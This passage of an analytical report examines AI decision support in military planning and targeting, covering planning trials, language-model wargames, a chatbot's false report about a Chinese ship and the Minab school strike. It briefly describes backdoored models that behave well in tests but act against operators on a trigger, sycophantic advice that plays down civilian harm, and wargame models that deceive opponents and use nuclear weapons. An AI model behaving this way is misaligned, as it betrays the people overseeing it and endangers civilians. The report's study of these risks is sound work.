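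Armies compensate for incomplete orders with commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat quote Clausewitz's principle that the means "can never be considered in isolation from their purpose". If the order is to seize a bridge by nightfall, the intent might be to get the supply column across the river before enemy reinforcements arrive. A lieutenant who knows this and finds the bridge destroyed can secure a shallow crossing upstream instead.

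The intent supplies what MYCIN's rules left out, and a language model that reads it may well suggest the same crossing. But a statement of intent also has open texture, and this one does not specify whether the lieutenant may force villagers out of their homes to clear the approach. She would fill that gap from her training, the law and what she knows of her commander. A system would need the same background and have to apply it correctly, which a good explanation of the intent does not guarantee.

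### The evacuation

The New Indian Express reports that Lieutenant General Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army staff, described a case that combines several of these gaps. Sensors detect movement in an area where only enemy troops should be, and the system recommends a strike, but it has no information about a civilian evacuation under way there. In Shinghal's account, the commander pauses and asks, "What does the system not know?"

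Suppose that 98 of the last 100 groups moving through the area were troops. On a normal day, that is a strong reason to think the next group is too. But suppose that during the evacuation, four civilian groups pass for every military one. If the sensors cannot tell them apart, the chance that a group is military is only 20 percent, while the system still reports 98 percent. A system that monitors for unusual conditions might detect the heavier traffic and refer the case to a person, but we could not tell from its record on normal days whether it would.

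An officer with causal knowledge can consider why people would be on this road. Families flee shelling, so if she knows that guns hit the nearby town last night, she should expect civilians before anyone reports them. She may also know what to look for. Suppose 90 percent of civilian groups and 10 percent of military ones include slow family cars. If a drone sees such cars, the chance that the group is military falls from 20 percent to about 3 percent. If it sees none, the chance rises to only about 69 percent. The officer should also consider that the enemy may hide troops among the refugees.

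Knowing the rule's purpose changes how she treats the recommendation. The standing instruction to treat all movement in the area as hostile made sense because the civilians had left, so soldiers could fire quickly without endangering them. Once civilians may be back, that reason no longer holds, even if nobody has cancelled the instruction.

The purpose also affects how much checking is worthwhile. If striking a civilian column is 1,000 times as bad as the delay, the earlier referral rule gives a threshold of 0.1 percent, so the commander should check even on a normal day, when the chance of error is 2 percent. The figure of 1,000 is a value judgment that no sensor record could supply. The first Additional Protocol also supports checking, since it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and to treat a person as a civilian if in doubt.

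But the commander can't learn that an evacuation is happening from reliability, causal knowledge or the purpose of the rule. Someone has to ask a relief agency or a liaison officer, who may know. Understanding helps mainly by prompting people to look for the missing fact. A wise commander with no radio contact might still make a mistake that a simple system with no understanding could avoid if it received evacuation notices.

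Shinghal's example is also a favorable case, because the commander asks the right question. Shinghal described strong pressures against asking it. The system may suggest a strike within seconds, and a commander who hesitates may later have to explain a missed opportunity.

### The same gaps for human commanders

The strongest case for using such systems is that commanders face these gaps too and often judge badly. The people who ordered the Kabul strike killed an aid worker and his family, even though they knew that a huge evacuation was under way and why the rules protected civilians, and had hours to watch.

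In 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's data showed it climbing. On that point, the ship's data would have informed the captain better than his crew did.

Shinghal argues that even a system with 90 percent accuracy should not act automatically, because the remaining 10 percent is too dangerous. That is a reasonable objection to removing the person from the decision, but it does not show that people do better. If officers with the same information and time were wrong in 15 percent of the same cases, refusing the system's advice could lead to more deaths. London's warning about lethal prejudice applies here as well as in hospitals.

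Besides error rates, a fair comparison between officers and a model would have to account for how severe the mistakes are, whether an enemy is trying to cause them, and whether they happen together. Suppose 100 units each face one decision with a 10 percent chance of error. The expected number of errors is ten whether the units rely on 100 officers or on copies of one model. But the officers' errors will partly vary from person to person, while an enemy who finds a trick that fools the model may fool all 100 units on the same day. Officers who share the same training and doctrine also have this weakness, but to a lesser degree.

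The comparison should also include a commander working with the system. Her knowledge helps if she makes different mistakes from the machine and has time to act when their answers differ. A staff can measure whether it helps with routes, fuel and repairs by counting successes. But experts disagree about which proportionality judgments are correct, so a commander's reliability in making them is about as hard to measure as the machine's.

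## Evidence from military planning trials, wargames and operations

In late 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in which officers and software planned for the same kinds of military problem. 48 percent of the officers' plans were judged workable, compared with 97 percent of the best program's. But a few months earlier, an Air Force general had warned that some machine-made plans would fail. In 2026, a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship.

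### How software produces a course of action

A course of action is a candidate plan for accomplishing a mission. US Army doctrine tells staffs to check that each one is feasible (the force has the time and resources for it), acceptable (its benefits justify the likely losses and risk), suitable (it achieves what the commander intends), complete, and different enough from the others to give a real choice. Software can check much of feasibility by calculating fuel, distance and time. Whether a plan is acceptable or suitable depends on values and purposes that the order may only partly state.

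The older way to build a planning tool is to write down what planners know. *Building a Tool for Battle Planning* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2005) describes a program for the US Army that turned an officer's rough concept into a detailed plan. The program broke each task into smaller ones, then scheduled them, chose routes, and estimated the enemy's reaction, the losses and the supplies used. A rule might add engineers to any river crossing and then add troops to protect the engineers. In an evaluation loosely modelled on the Turing test, the program's plans compared well with those of human planners. MYCIN's developers had found much the same in medicine, also using rules supplied by experts.

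Other tools generate many variants of a plan, run each one repeatedly against a simulated enemy, and rank them by their average results. Suppose the northern road succeeds in 700 of 1,000 simulated runs and the southern road in 640. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but if the designers assumed that the enemy always guards the bridge, and the real enemy is guarding the ford instead, the southern road may be the better choice.

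Language models need less preparation. In *COA-GPT* (2024), the US Army researchers Goecks and Waytowich gave a model relevant doctrine and a description of the mission, forces and terrain. It wrote courses of action within seconds and revised them when a commander commented. They tested it in a military version of the computer game StarCraft II. A language model can read a statement of the commander's intent, which a simulation can't, but it can also write a fluent plan in which the aircraft run out of fuel. A separate program that does the arithmetic can catch such mistakes, but only the kinds its designers thought to check for.

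### The DASH experiments

The Air Force's trials are called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. An experimental unit in Las Vegas hosted them in 2025, and software developers applied their tools to simulated combat problems.

The U.S. Department of War reported that in the second trial the software answered in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, with about the same accuracy. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff. It also quoted Major General Robert Claude's warning that, "for the foreseeable future", a person would have to check that the plans were viable. In a later article on recent Air Force tests, Breaking Defense (2026) described the planning algorithms' errors as subtle, and subtle errors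 take longer to find.

The volume of output makes checking harder. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70 percent of a tool's plans are valid, 90 of those 300 are invalid, and an officer who gives each plan one minute needs five hours to find them. She would probably read only the first few, so she needs to know how often the tool's top choices are valid, which she cannot learn from the average.

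One tool produced valid plans 70 percent of the time, and the Department of War reported that changing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90 percent. One fault therefore accounted for more than two-thirds of the tool's invalid plans. Developers could fix most of the problem at once, but until they do, many of the plans a user is comparing may share the same fault.

The third trial produced the most striking figures, 90 percent for speed and 97 percent for the quality of the plans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports both.

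| | Software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under one minute; "up to 90%" faster than traditional methods | About 19 minutes |
| Share of plans viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best tool | 48% |

The speed figures are only approximate, since a tool that took under a minute would be about 95 percent faster than people who took 19 minutes. Seven teams brought tools, six from industry and one from the host unit, and operators from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom took part. According to Indian Defense News' *U.S. Air Force Reveals AI Outperformed Human Planners* (2026), the problems included planning airstrikes, rerouting aircraft after damage to their base, investigating unusual signals and defending a disabled ship. The software had to account for risk, fuel, time, routes and the mix of forces. Computers are good at handling that many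 constraints, so their advantage here is plausible.

The size of the advantage is uncertain. Henley does not report who judged the plans, what made a plan "viable and tactically valid", how many plans the judges scored, or whether they knew which ones came from machines. Yu and colleagues did publish all of this for the MYCIN study. Henley also does not describe what briefing material each side received or how much time the people had. If the judges asked only whether a plan could be carried out, the 97 percent figure is little evidence of whether it served the commander's purpose.

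The comparison is also between the best tool and typical human performance. If all seven tools were equally good, with 85 percent of their plans valid, and the judges scored 30 plans from each, luck alone would be expected to raise the top score to about 93 percent. The best of several human teams would likewise have scored above 48 percent.

Inexperience, unfamiliar tasks and time pressure could each explain part of the low human figure. Henley does not give the operators' experience, but the two participants quoted are a first lieutenant and a captain, both junior ranks. A battle manager who normally directs aircraft may do poorly on a cyber operations problem, but that would reveal little about how an experienced staff would perform. The 48 percent is also a rate per option, and a team needs only one workable option. If a team wrote three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance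 of being workable, it would have at least one workable plan 86 percent of the time, though it might not choose that plan.

The first lieutenant, Ashley Nguyen, was sceptical of the tools at first but came to trust them more. She described some of their output as "about 80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. This suggests that plans could be judged viable and still need an officer's work. The Air Force expects people to correct the plans such tools produce, but Henley gives no separate score for corrected plans.

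The trial also left out much that makes planning hard. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so people introduced its effects manually, for instance by declaring an airfield closed. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, reported that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but he warned that language models might not recognize military jargon and acronyms. DASH is therefore reasonable evidence that software can quickly assemble feasible plans in a well-specified simulation, but it did not test whether those plans would work against an enemy trying to defeat them.

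### Language models in simulated crises

Language models can also advise on whether to fight at all, and researchers have studied this mainly through wargames. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 kinds of action, from negotiation to full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers tested five models in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

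All five models sometimes escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet trained to follow instructions or behave safely. Its output included "We have it! Let's use it" as one reason for a nuclear strike.

Rivera and colleagues measured escalation by giving each action a weight, from −2 for a peaceful gesture to 60 for nuclear use, so thirty peaceful gestures cancel out one nuclear strike. The scale can be used to compare how aggressive models are, but not to measure harm. The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have been calmer.

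*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The 214 experts played in teams, and the models played the same roles. The models and the experts broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. How aggressive the models were depended on which one played and on whether it decided directly or first wrote out a discussion among the members of its team.

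The simulated discussions had what the researchers called "farcical harmony". Telling a model that its players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices. A staff using such a model to rehearse how an unusually reckless opponent might behave would have learned little, even though the model's overall choices looked reasonable.

A model can also give different answers to the same question. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) repeatedly asked five models for free-text answers to crisis questions and compared the meaning of the answers. Each model's answers to the same question differed in substance. A commander who asks once and receives a confidently worded paragraph cannot tell that a second request might have produced different advice.

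These models are now old. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer ones: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each of 21 games, two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne also included accidents that made an action more severe than the model had intended.

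At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, and at most they reduced the violence. Threats provoked retaliation more often than they made the other side back down.

Payne found that the models reasoned about what their opponents believed, tried to deceive them, and assessed their own ability to predict them. If he is right, the models had a fair part of what this report calls domain understanding and still treated a tactical nuclear weapon as just another step in escalation. Their failure did not come from a lack of insight into their opponents, and understanding an opponent does not make a model reluctant to kill people.

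GPT-5.2 was restrained in games with no fixed end but escalated sharply as a known deadline approached. A ministry that tested it only in open-ended games might have concluded that it was a cautious adviser.

Such games can show that a failure is possible, since one instance is enough, but they are limited evidence about advice in a real crisis. The 95 percent figure does not estimate how often a model would recommend nuclear weapons to a president. Payne's models played leaders in a contest where the goal was to win, and their choices may well reflect that it was a game. An adviser, by contrast, answers to someone who can refuse the advice and will probably ask about its consequences. No experts played the same 21 games, so it is also unclear how much of the escalation came from the models and how much from the game.

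### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed in September that the report was wrong. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described how the military began to act on it. According to Ynet's summary of the story, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked at the report more closely.

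An analyst in a special operations command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

CNN relied on anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command responded to its questions. One source called the report "entirely false", but CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* adds that nobody has disclosed which material the chatbot got wrong, what checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew the interpretation was mistaken.

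Several failures could explain these facts. The chatbot may have lacked the domain knowledge to distinguish harmless industrial materials from dangerous ones. The manifest may have been vague or wrong, which would be a data problem. Or the chatbot may have linked an intercepted message about one cargo to a different ship. Each failure would need a different fix, and we cannot tell from the published accounts which occurred.

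The human part of the failure is clearer. Whatever the analyst believed, nobody checked the finding well enough to catch the error before it went out, and the second use of AI made this harder to notice. Officers are used to treating a report in the standard format as an analyst's work, so the format made the chatbot's answer seem credible when nobody had established that it was.

An analyst who knew how rare such cargoes are would have had a reason to double-check. Suppose that one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and that the chatbot flags every such cargo but also wrongly flags one harmless cargo in 1,000. Among 10,000 ships, it would flag one correctly and about ten by mistake, so only about 9 percent of its alarms would be correct. Earlier grounds for suspecting this particular ship would raise that figure, but a 99.9 percent success rate on harmless cargoes would not by itself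 justify sending a boarding party.

The conditions that produced the error affect more than one analyst. Officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools and that there is no single standard for verifying the output. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* also reports claims from CNN's sources that AI is putting analysts under pressure to work faster and that younger analysts are more likely to trust it without enough scrutiny. These are impressions rather than measurements. The outcome gives some support to the view that someone in the team must understand the domain, because officials who questioned the report stopped the operation, though only just in time.

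### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises Bloomberg's account of the Pentagon's investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission counted more than 150 deaths in all and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

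The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, investigators reportedly found that satellite images going back almost a decade showed changes at the site, with walls and separate entrances dividing it from the base, a playground and sports markings. They also reportedly found that an analyst had noticed some of this as early as 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the targeting database.

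The military was using the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that combines satellite images with other intelligence and helps staffs plan strikes. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel at Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies.

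So the staff apparently believed that Maven checked for out-of-date records, which its maker did not consider part of the system's function. Their belief would have been reasonable only if someone had tested the system on records known to be out of date and found that it caught them. Good results at sorting and displaying intelligence are not evidence that it can do this.

Much about AI's part remains unsettled:

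- **Reported by officials, but not published by the Pentagon:** the database was wrong, staff used Maven to prepare the strikes, and some of them relied on it too much.
- **Disputed or unclear:** whether Maven proposed the school as a target or merely passed along an entry that people had made years before. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that Maven recommended the site, which other summaries of the same reporting leave out.
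- **Not established:** that a machine decided to attack. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but that was his opinion.

The investigation began in March, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late October. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

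Bad data is the best-supported explanation for the strike on the school. A planner who reasoned perfectly from the database would still have concluded that the site was military. People have made the same mistake without AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, after staff relied on maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location. It is therefore quite possible that a staff without Maven would have struck the school too.

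Domain understanding could have exposed the error in the data. Someone who knows that armies give up buildings, and that towns put them to new uses, will ask how old an entry is and look at a recent picture, where the playground would have been easy to see. The analyst in 2019 had seen what was there, but that knowledge stayed within part of the organisation and never reached the people who needed it. This is the practical weakness of relying on a team's understanding, and here the consequences were far worse than a late supply column.

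The pace of the operation left less time for questions. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said the order for an overwhelming opening attack had shortened the time to finalise the target list. They also mentioned cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians. If software lets a headquarters prepare ten times as many targets with the same number of reviewers, those reviewers can give each target only a tenth of the attention, even if the software makes no mistakes.

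### What developers have said

Two days before the Minab strike, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on the company's dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use Claude models. He wrote that today's leading systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", meaning weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. He did not object to such weapons in principle, and said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable.

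The government responded by ordering its agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the attack on Iran still used those tools. That does not connect them to the school, since the attack covered many targets. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* describes the ban as brief and lists other companies that have since made agreements with the military, including SpaceXAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI also reached one and said it ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons.

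These statements come from companies with commercial and political interests in the dispute, but a company's admission that its own product is not reliable enough is more credible than a claim that it is. The admission is also narrow, because Amodei listed intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude in his statement and raised no similar doubt about them.

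On this view, planning and analysis are different because a person checks the model's output before it has any effect. The safety of decision support then depends on how often that person catches mistakes, and neither company gave a figure for this. Officials caught the error about the Chinese ship when aircraft were already in the air. Missiles hit the school at Minab even though, as far as anyone has established, people made the final decision.

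## What justifies trusting a recommendation

People could have rejected both the report about the Chinese ship and the database entry for the school in Minab. Whether a person is justified in acting on such information depends on what she knows about the system and the case, and on how much harm a mistake could do.

### Reliance, trust and action

Relying on a tool is different from trusting a person. A commander relies on a bridge when she plans on it holding. She trusts her engineer when she also counts on the engineer's honesty. She will be disappointed if the bridge falls, but she can fairly feel betrayed if the engineer hid a crack to avoid blame. Holm (2023) applies this distinction to doctors in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. Holm holds that nobody can genuinely trust an opaque system, because it cannot have the right motives, but that doctors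 can rely on it if careful validation has shown it to be accurate.

On this view, the commander can judge a planning tool by how often it is right, without asking whether it means well. That seems mostly correct, with two complications. The people who build and sell the tool have motives, and she may have to trust what they tell her about their tests. Some systems can also fail in ways that resemble dishonesty. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the research group IAPS, lists failures that researchers have observed in experiments. One is a model that someone has tampered with so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a trigger appears. Another is a tendency to give operators the answers they want, which in war could mean playing down civilian harm. A good test record is weaker evidence about such a system, much as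 good behaviour under supervision is weaker evidence about a dishonest clerk.

Believing a recommendation also takes less support than acting on it. Suppose a system with a sound record gives a 95 percent chance that a building is an enemy depot. The commander may reasonably believe that it is one. But she should act on that belief only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected harm, which works out to:

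> act when the chance of being right exceeds harm if wrong ÷ (harm if wrong + benefit if right)

A 95 percent probability that a building is a depot is more than enough to justify sending a drone for a closer look, because doing so causes little harm if the building is a school. If bombing a school is 50 times as bad as destroying a depot is good, a strike requires a probability above 50/51, or about 98 percent, so the same evidence does not justify it.

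The figure of 50 is a value judgment, like the earlier weights for delay and harm. In medicine, that judgment is partly the patient's to make. In Holm's example, a patient may reject an otherwise promising treatment because it would end an activity that matters greatly to her.

### Four candidate conditions

Being justified in following advice might require at least four things: a track record on relevant cases, a way to tell when the present case falls outside that record, a user who can check the advice, and someone answerable for the result. Each is unnecessary in some situations.

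A user who can check the whole answer doesn't need a track record to trust it. If a brand-new tool proposes how to load ten trucks, a sergeant can add up the weights and see whether the plan works. But few recommendations can be checked this fully. A commander advised to take the northern road can confirm that it is passable now, but not that it will stay free of ambushes until dark. For that she needs a track record, either the tool's or her advisers'.

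A system's track record supports its current advice only if the current case resembles the cases in that record. In arithmetic this is guaranteed, so no one has to check. On a battlefield, a flood or an evacuation can change the conditions, and there must be some way to catch this. The system can decline to give advice, provided its confidence is reliable on unfamiliar cases. An officer can also notice the change, or an order can restrict the tool to conditions the record covers, such as dry roads. This safeguard is probably the hardest condition to do without in war, because an enemy has good reason to create cases outside the record.

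People often rely sensibly on things they cannot check, such as the satellite navigation that shows a convoy where it is. If a system is right more often than its user, and she doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, her corrections may do harm. She needs to check a recommendation when the decision requires a lower error rate than the system's record can support. In the depot example, the commander needs 98 percent reliability before she orders a strike, but the tool's past successes support only 95 percent.

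Making someone answerable for the result can improve later recommendations, because a person who expects questions has a reason to test the tool and keep its database current. It does not make today's recommendation more likely to be correct. Accountability matters most when other people bear the harm. A commander who orders an attack owes others an explanation, while a hiker who follows a bad route alone may not. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* contains the International Committee of the Red Cross's observations on a study it commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel. The Committee holds that people must judge whether an attack is lawful, and that neither they nor their superiors can transfer responsibility for that judgment to a computer program.

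### What a checker adds

Suppose an AI system gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases, and a commander working alone would get 70 right. She reviews every recommendation, catches 10 of the system's 20 errors and wrongly doubts 8 of its 80 correct recommendations.

| | She accepts | She doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | 72 | 8 |
| Advice is wrong | 10 | 10 |

She decides the 18 doubted cases herself and gets 70 percent of them right, or 12.6. With the 72 correct recommendations she accepted, the team is right 84.6 percent of the time, which is better than either could do alone. Now suppose she doubts 18 cases at random. Of the 82 recommendations she accepts, 65.6 are right, and she again gets 12.6 of the other 18 right herself. The team is then right 78.2 percent of the time, which is worse than the AI alone.

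The difference follows from a simple rule:

> team's accuracy = AI's accuracy + share of cases doubted × (commander's accuracy on those cases − AI's accuracy on those cases)

In the first version, the AI was right in 8 of the 18 doubted cases, or 44 percent, so the commander's 70 percent was an improvement. In the second, the AI was right in 80 percent of them, above her 70 percent. She was equally skilled and intervened equally often in both versions, so the gain in the first came entirely from spotting errors case by case. The example may overstate her accuracy, since cases the system gets wrong could be hard for her too, but the team still gains if she gets more than 44 percent of the doubted cases right.

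The commander needs more than a second opinion to spot the system's errors. Suppose each case has two options and her mistakes are independent of the system's. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 24 of those, or 63 percent. If she knows only that they disagree, she should still follow the system. To improve on it, she has to know of something that makes the system less reliable than usual in this case, or makes her more reliable.

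A planner who doubts a route recommended by an AI tool might know from the tool's record that it does badly in floods, which doesn't require understanding why. She might know something that nobody entered into the system, such as news of an evacuation. Or she might understand the domain well enough to see that the route takes heavy trucks over soaked ground. The record covers only the kinds of failure that people have already counted, while domain understanding can also help her spot new kinds if she has time to use it.

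### Experiments with people and AI

Experiments have not usually found the kind of success described in the team example. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, before today's leading models existed. On average, people did 0.64 standard deviations better with AI than without it, but the teams did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The second comparison is demanding, because someone choosing between the person and the AI in advance may not know which will do better.

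The average combines two opposite results. When people alone outperformed the AI, teams did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, as it does in the team example, teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss, people got similar AI help with different tasks. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI. If so, users tend to be unable to catch errors in the tasks where they most need help, as with MYCIN's inexperienced doctors.

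People who check an AI's advice can make worse decisions than if they had accepted all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars to judge whether the prices of 16 cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each car from its photographs and specifications, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was right 75 percent of the time. Participants rejected 39 percent of the wrong advice, but also 28 percent of the correct advice. They made the right decision about 64 percent of the time, 11 points less than if they had always agreed with the AI. Rejecting the same share of advice at random would have given about 60 percent, so they had some ability to spot errors, but far too little to justify overruling the AI so often.

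Trained officers might do better than car buyers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 university-educated young people from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

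On the easier pictures, where participants could see enough to work out the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjustments for differences such as age and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain this encouraging result, although they acknowledge that their study cannot prove it. But the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and they were better at the task. In practice rounds they classified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public managed 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The analysis also adjusted for practice scores, but people who can hardly do a task have a good reason to take advice.

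Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is questionable because the number of trials matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the count apparently includes people who kept a first answer that already agreed with the advice.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, whereas the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but the description in this experiment was uninformative because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. The cadets were responding to a claim about testing, which a supplier could make with little evidence.

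### When explanations help

In the used-car experiment, some participants also received a written explanation, separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, or both. With both, accuracy rose from 61.8 to 66.9 percent, but participants did not get better at telling good advice from bad. They accepted 77 percent of the correct advice, up from 68 percent, and rejected only 35 percent of the wrong advice, down from 44 percent. Agreeing more often improved their results because the AI was right three times in four. If it had been right only a quarter of the time, as might happen when an enemy feeds it false reports, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about four points.

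*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as being able to distinguish a system's correct advice from its incorrect advice and acting on the difference. By this definition, someone who accepts everything from an accurate system is merely complying with it, even though they may get good results.

Explanations made people accept more correct advice but had no clear effect on how often they rejected wrong advice. Separate verdicts from the photographs and specifications also made people accept more correct advice, but they rejected less of the wrong advice. Participants took agreement between the verdicts as a reason to follow the AI, although it was no more accurate in those cases. They made no use of conflicts between the verdicts.

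Explanations helped more in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024), an experiment in which 180 participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars. They made a first decision using charts of the planned descent, such as its speed and heating, then decided again after seeing the AI's advice. The AI was right 60 percent of the time and failed in particular weather conditions. Participants with no further help made the right final decision about 70 percent of the time. Either a one-sentence explanation of the AI's advice or information about the weather and other landing conditions raised this to about 80 percent.

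These explanations cited charts that participants could look at. When the AI was wrong, the charts were ambiguous or contradicted its advice, so a careful reader could catch the mistake. This may be why the explanations helped. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rely on AI more appropriately when they can verify its claims. When a language model invents a persuasive justification, its user has no such evidence to check.

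People who saw information about conditions, though, were better at identifying when the AI failed, while those who received only an explanation deferred to the AI slightly more. Srivastava and Feigh took the data for the groups without explanations from their earlier experiments, which makes the comparison less secure than one from a single randomised trial. Even with help, participants agreed with wrong advice about 40 percent of the time.

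People may also trust an adviser simply because it agrees with them. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 263 people with no medical training chose which casualties to treat in simulated emergencies. They then rated their trust in artificial decision-makers that had made either the same choice or the opposite one in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the choices matched. Leaving out explanations seemed to reduce trust, but this may have been chance (p = 0.10). The study's statistical tests do not support its claim that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the decision-maker.

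Smith and colleagues measured stated trust in scenarios with no agreed right answer, so their study does not show whether anyone relied on good advice or rejected bad advice. It does give a reason to be suspicious of surveys in which officers report that they trust a tool, because a tool that shared all of a commander's mistakes would probably score very well.

### Alternatives to a bare recommendation

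*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into those that help people understand the system, such as explanations or confidence figures, and those that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves, such as making them decide before they see the recommendation. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, reviews experiments with the second approach. The approach slightly reduced acceptance of wrong advice but did not significantly improve overall performance, and participants liked it least.

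Miller would often leave out the recommendation. Instead, the user would propose a hypothesis and the system would supply evidence for and against it. His prototype for skin disease narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who suspects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour and scarring support her hypothesis, while its asymmetric shape and recent change of colour count against it. She can then ask for the evidence on melanoma. Similarly, a commander who favours the northern road might learn that its surface is firm but that no column has used it without an escort.

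This fits some evidence about how experts make good decisions. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Those who formed an early opinion and then looked for evidence against it did best.

Miller's paper is a proposal and does not test whether such a system improves decisions. He concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence as well, and that his approach takes more mental effort. He recommends it for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where people have time to explore. When the system is more accurate than the person, withholding its recommendation can also lead to more errors. If seeing evidence on both sides raised the commander's accuracy from 70 to 76 percent, she would still do better by following the tool that is right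 80 percent of the time, so hiding its recommendation could be another case of what London called a lethal prejudice.

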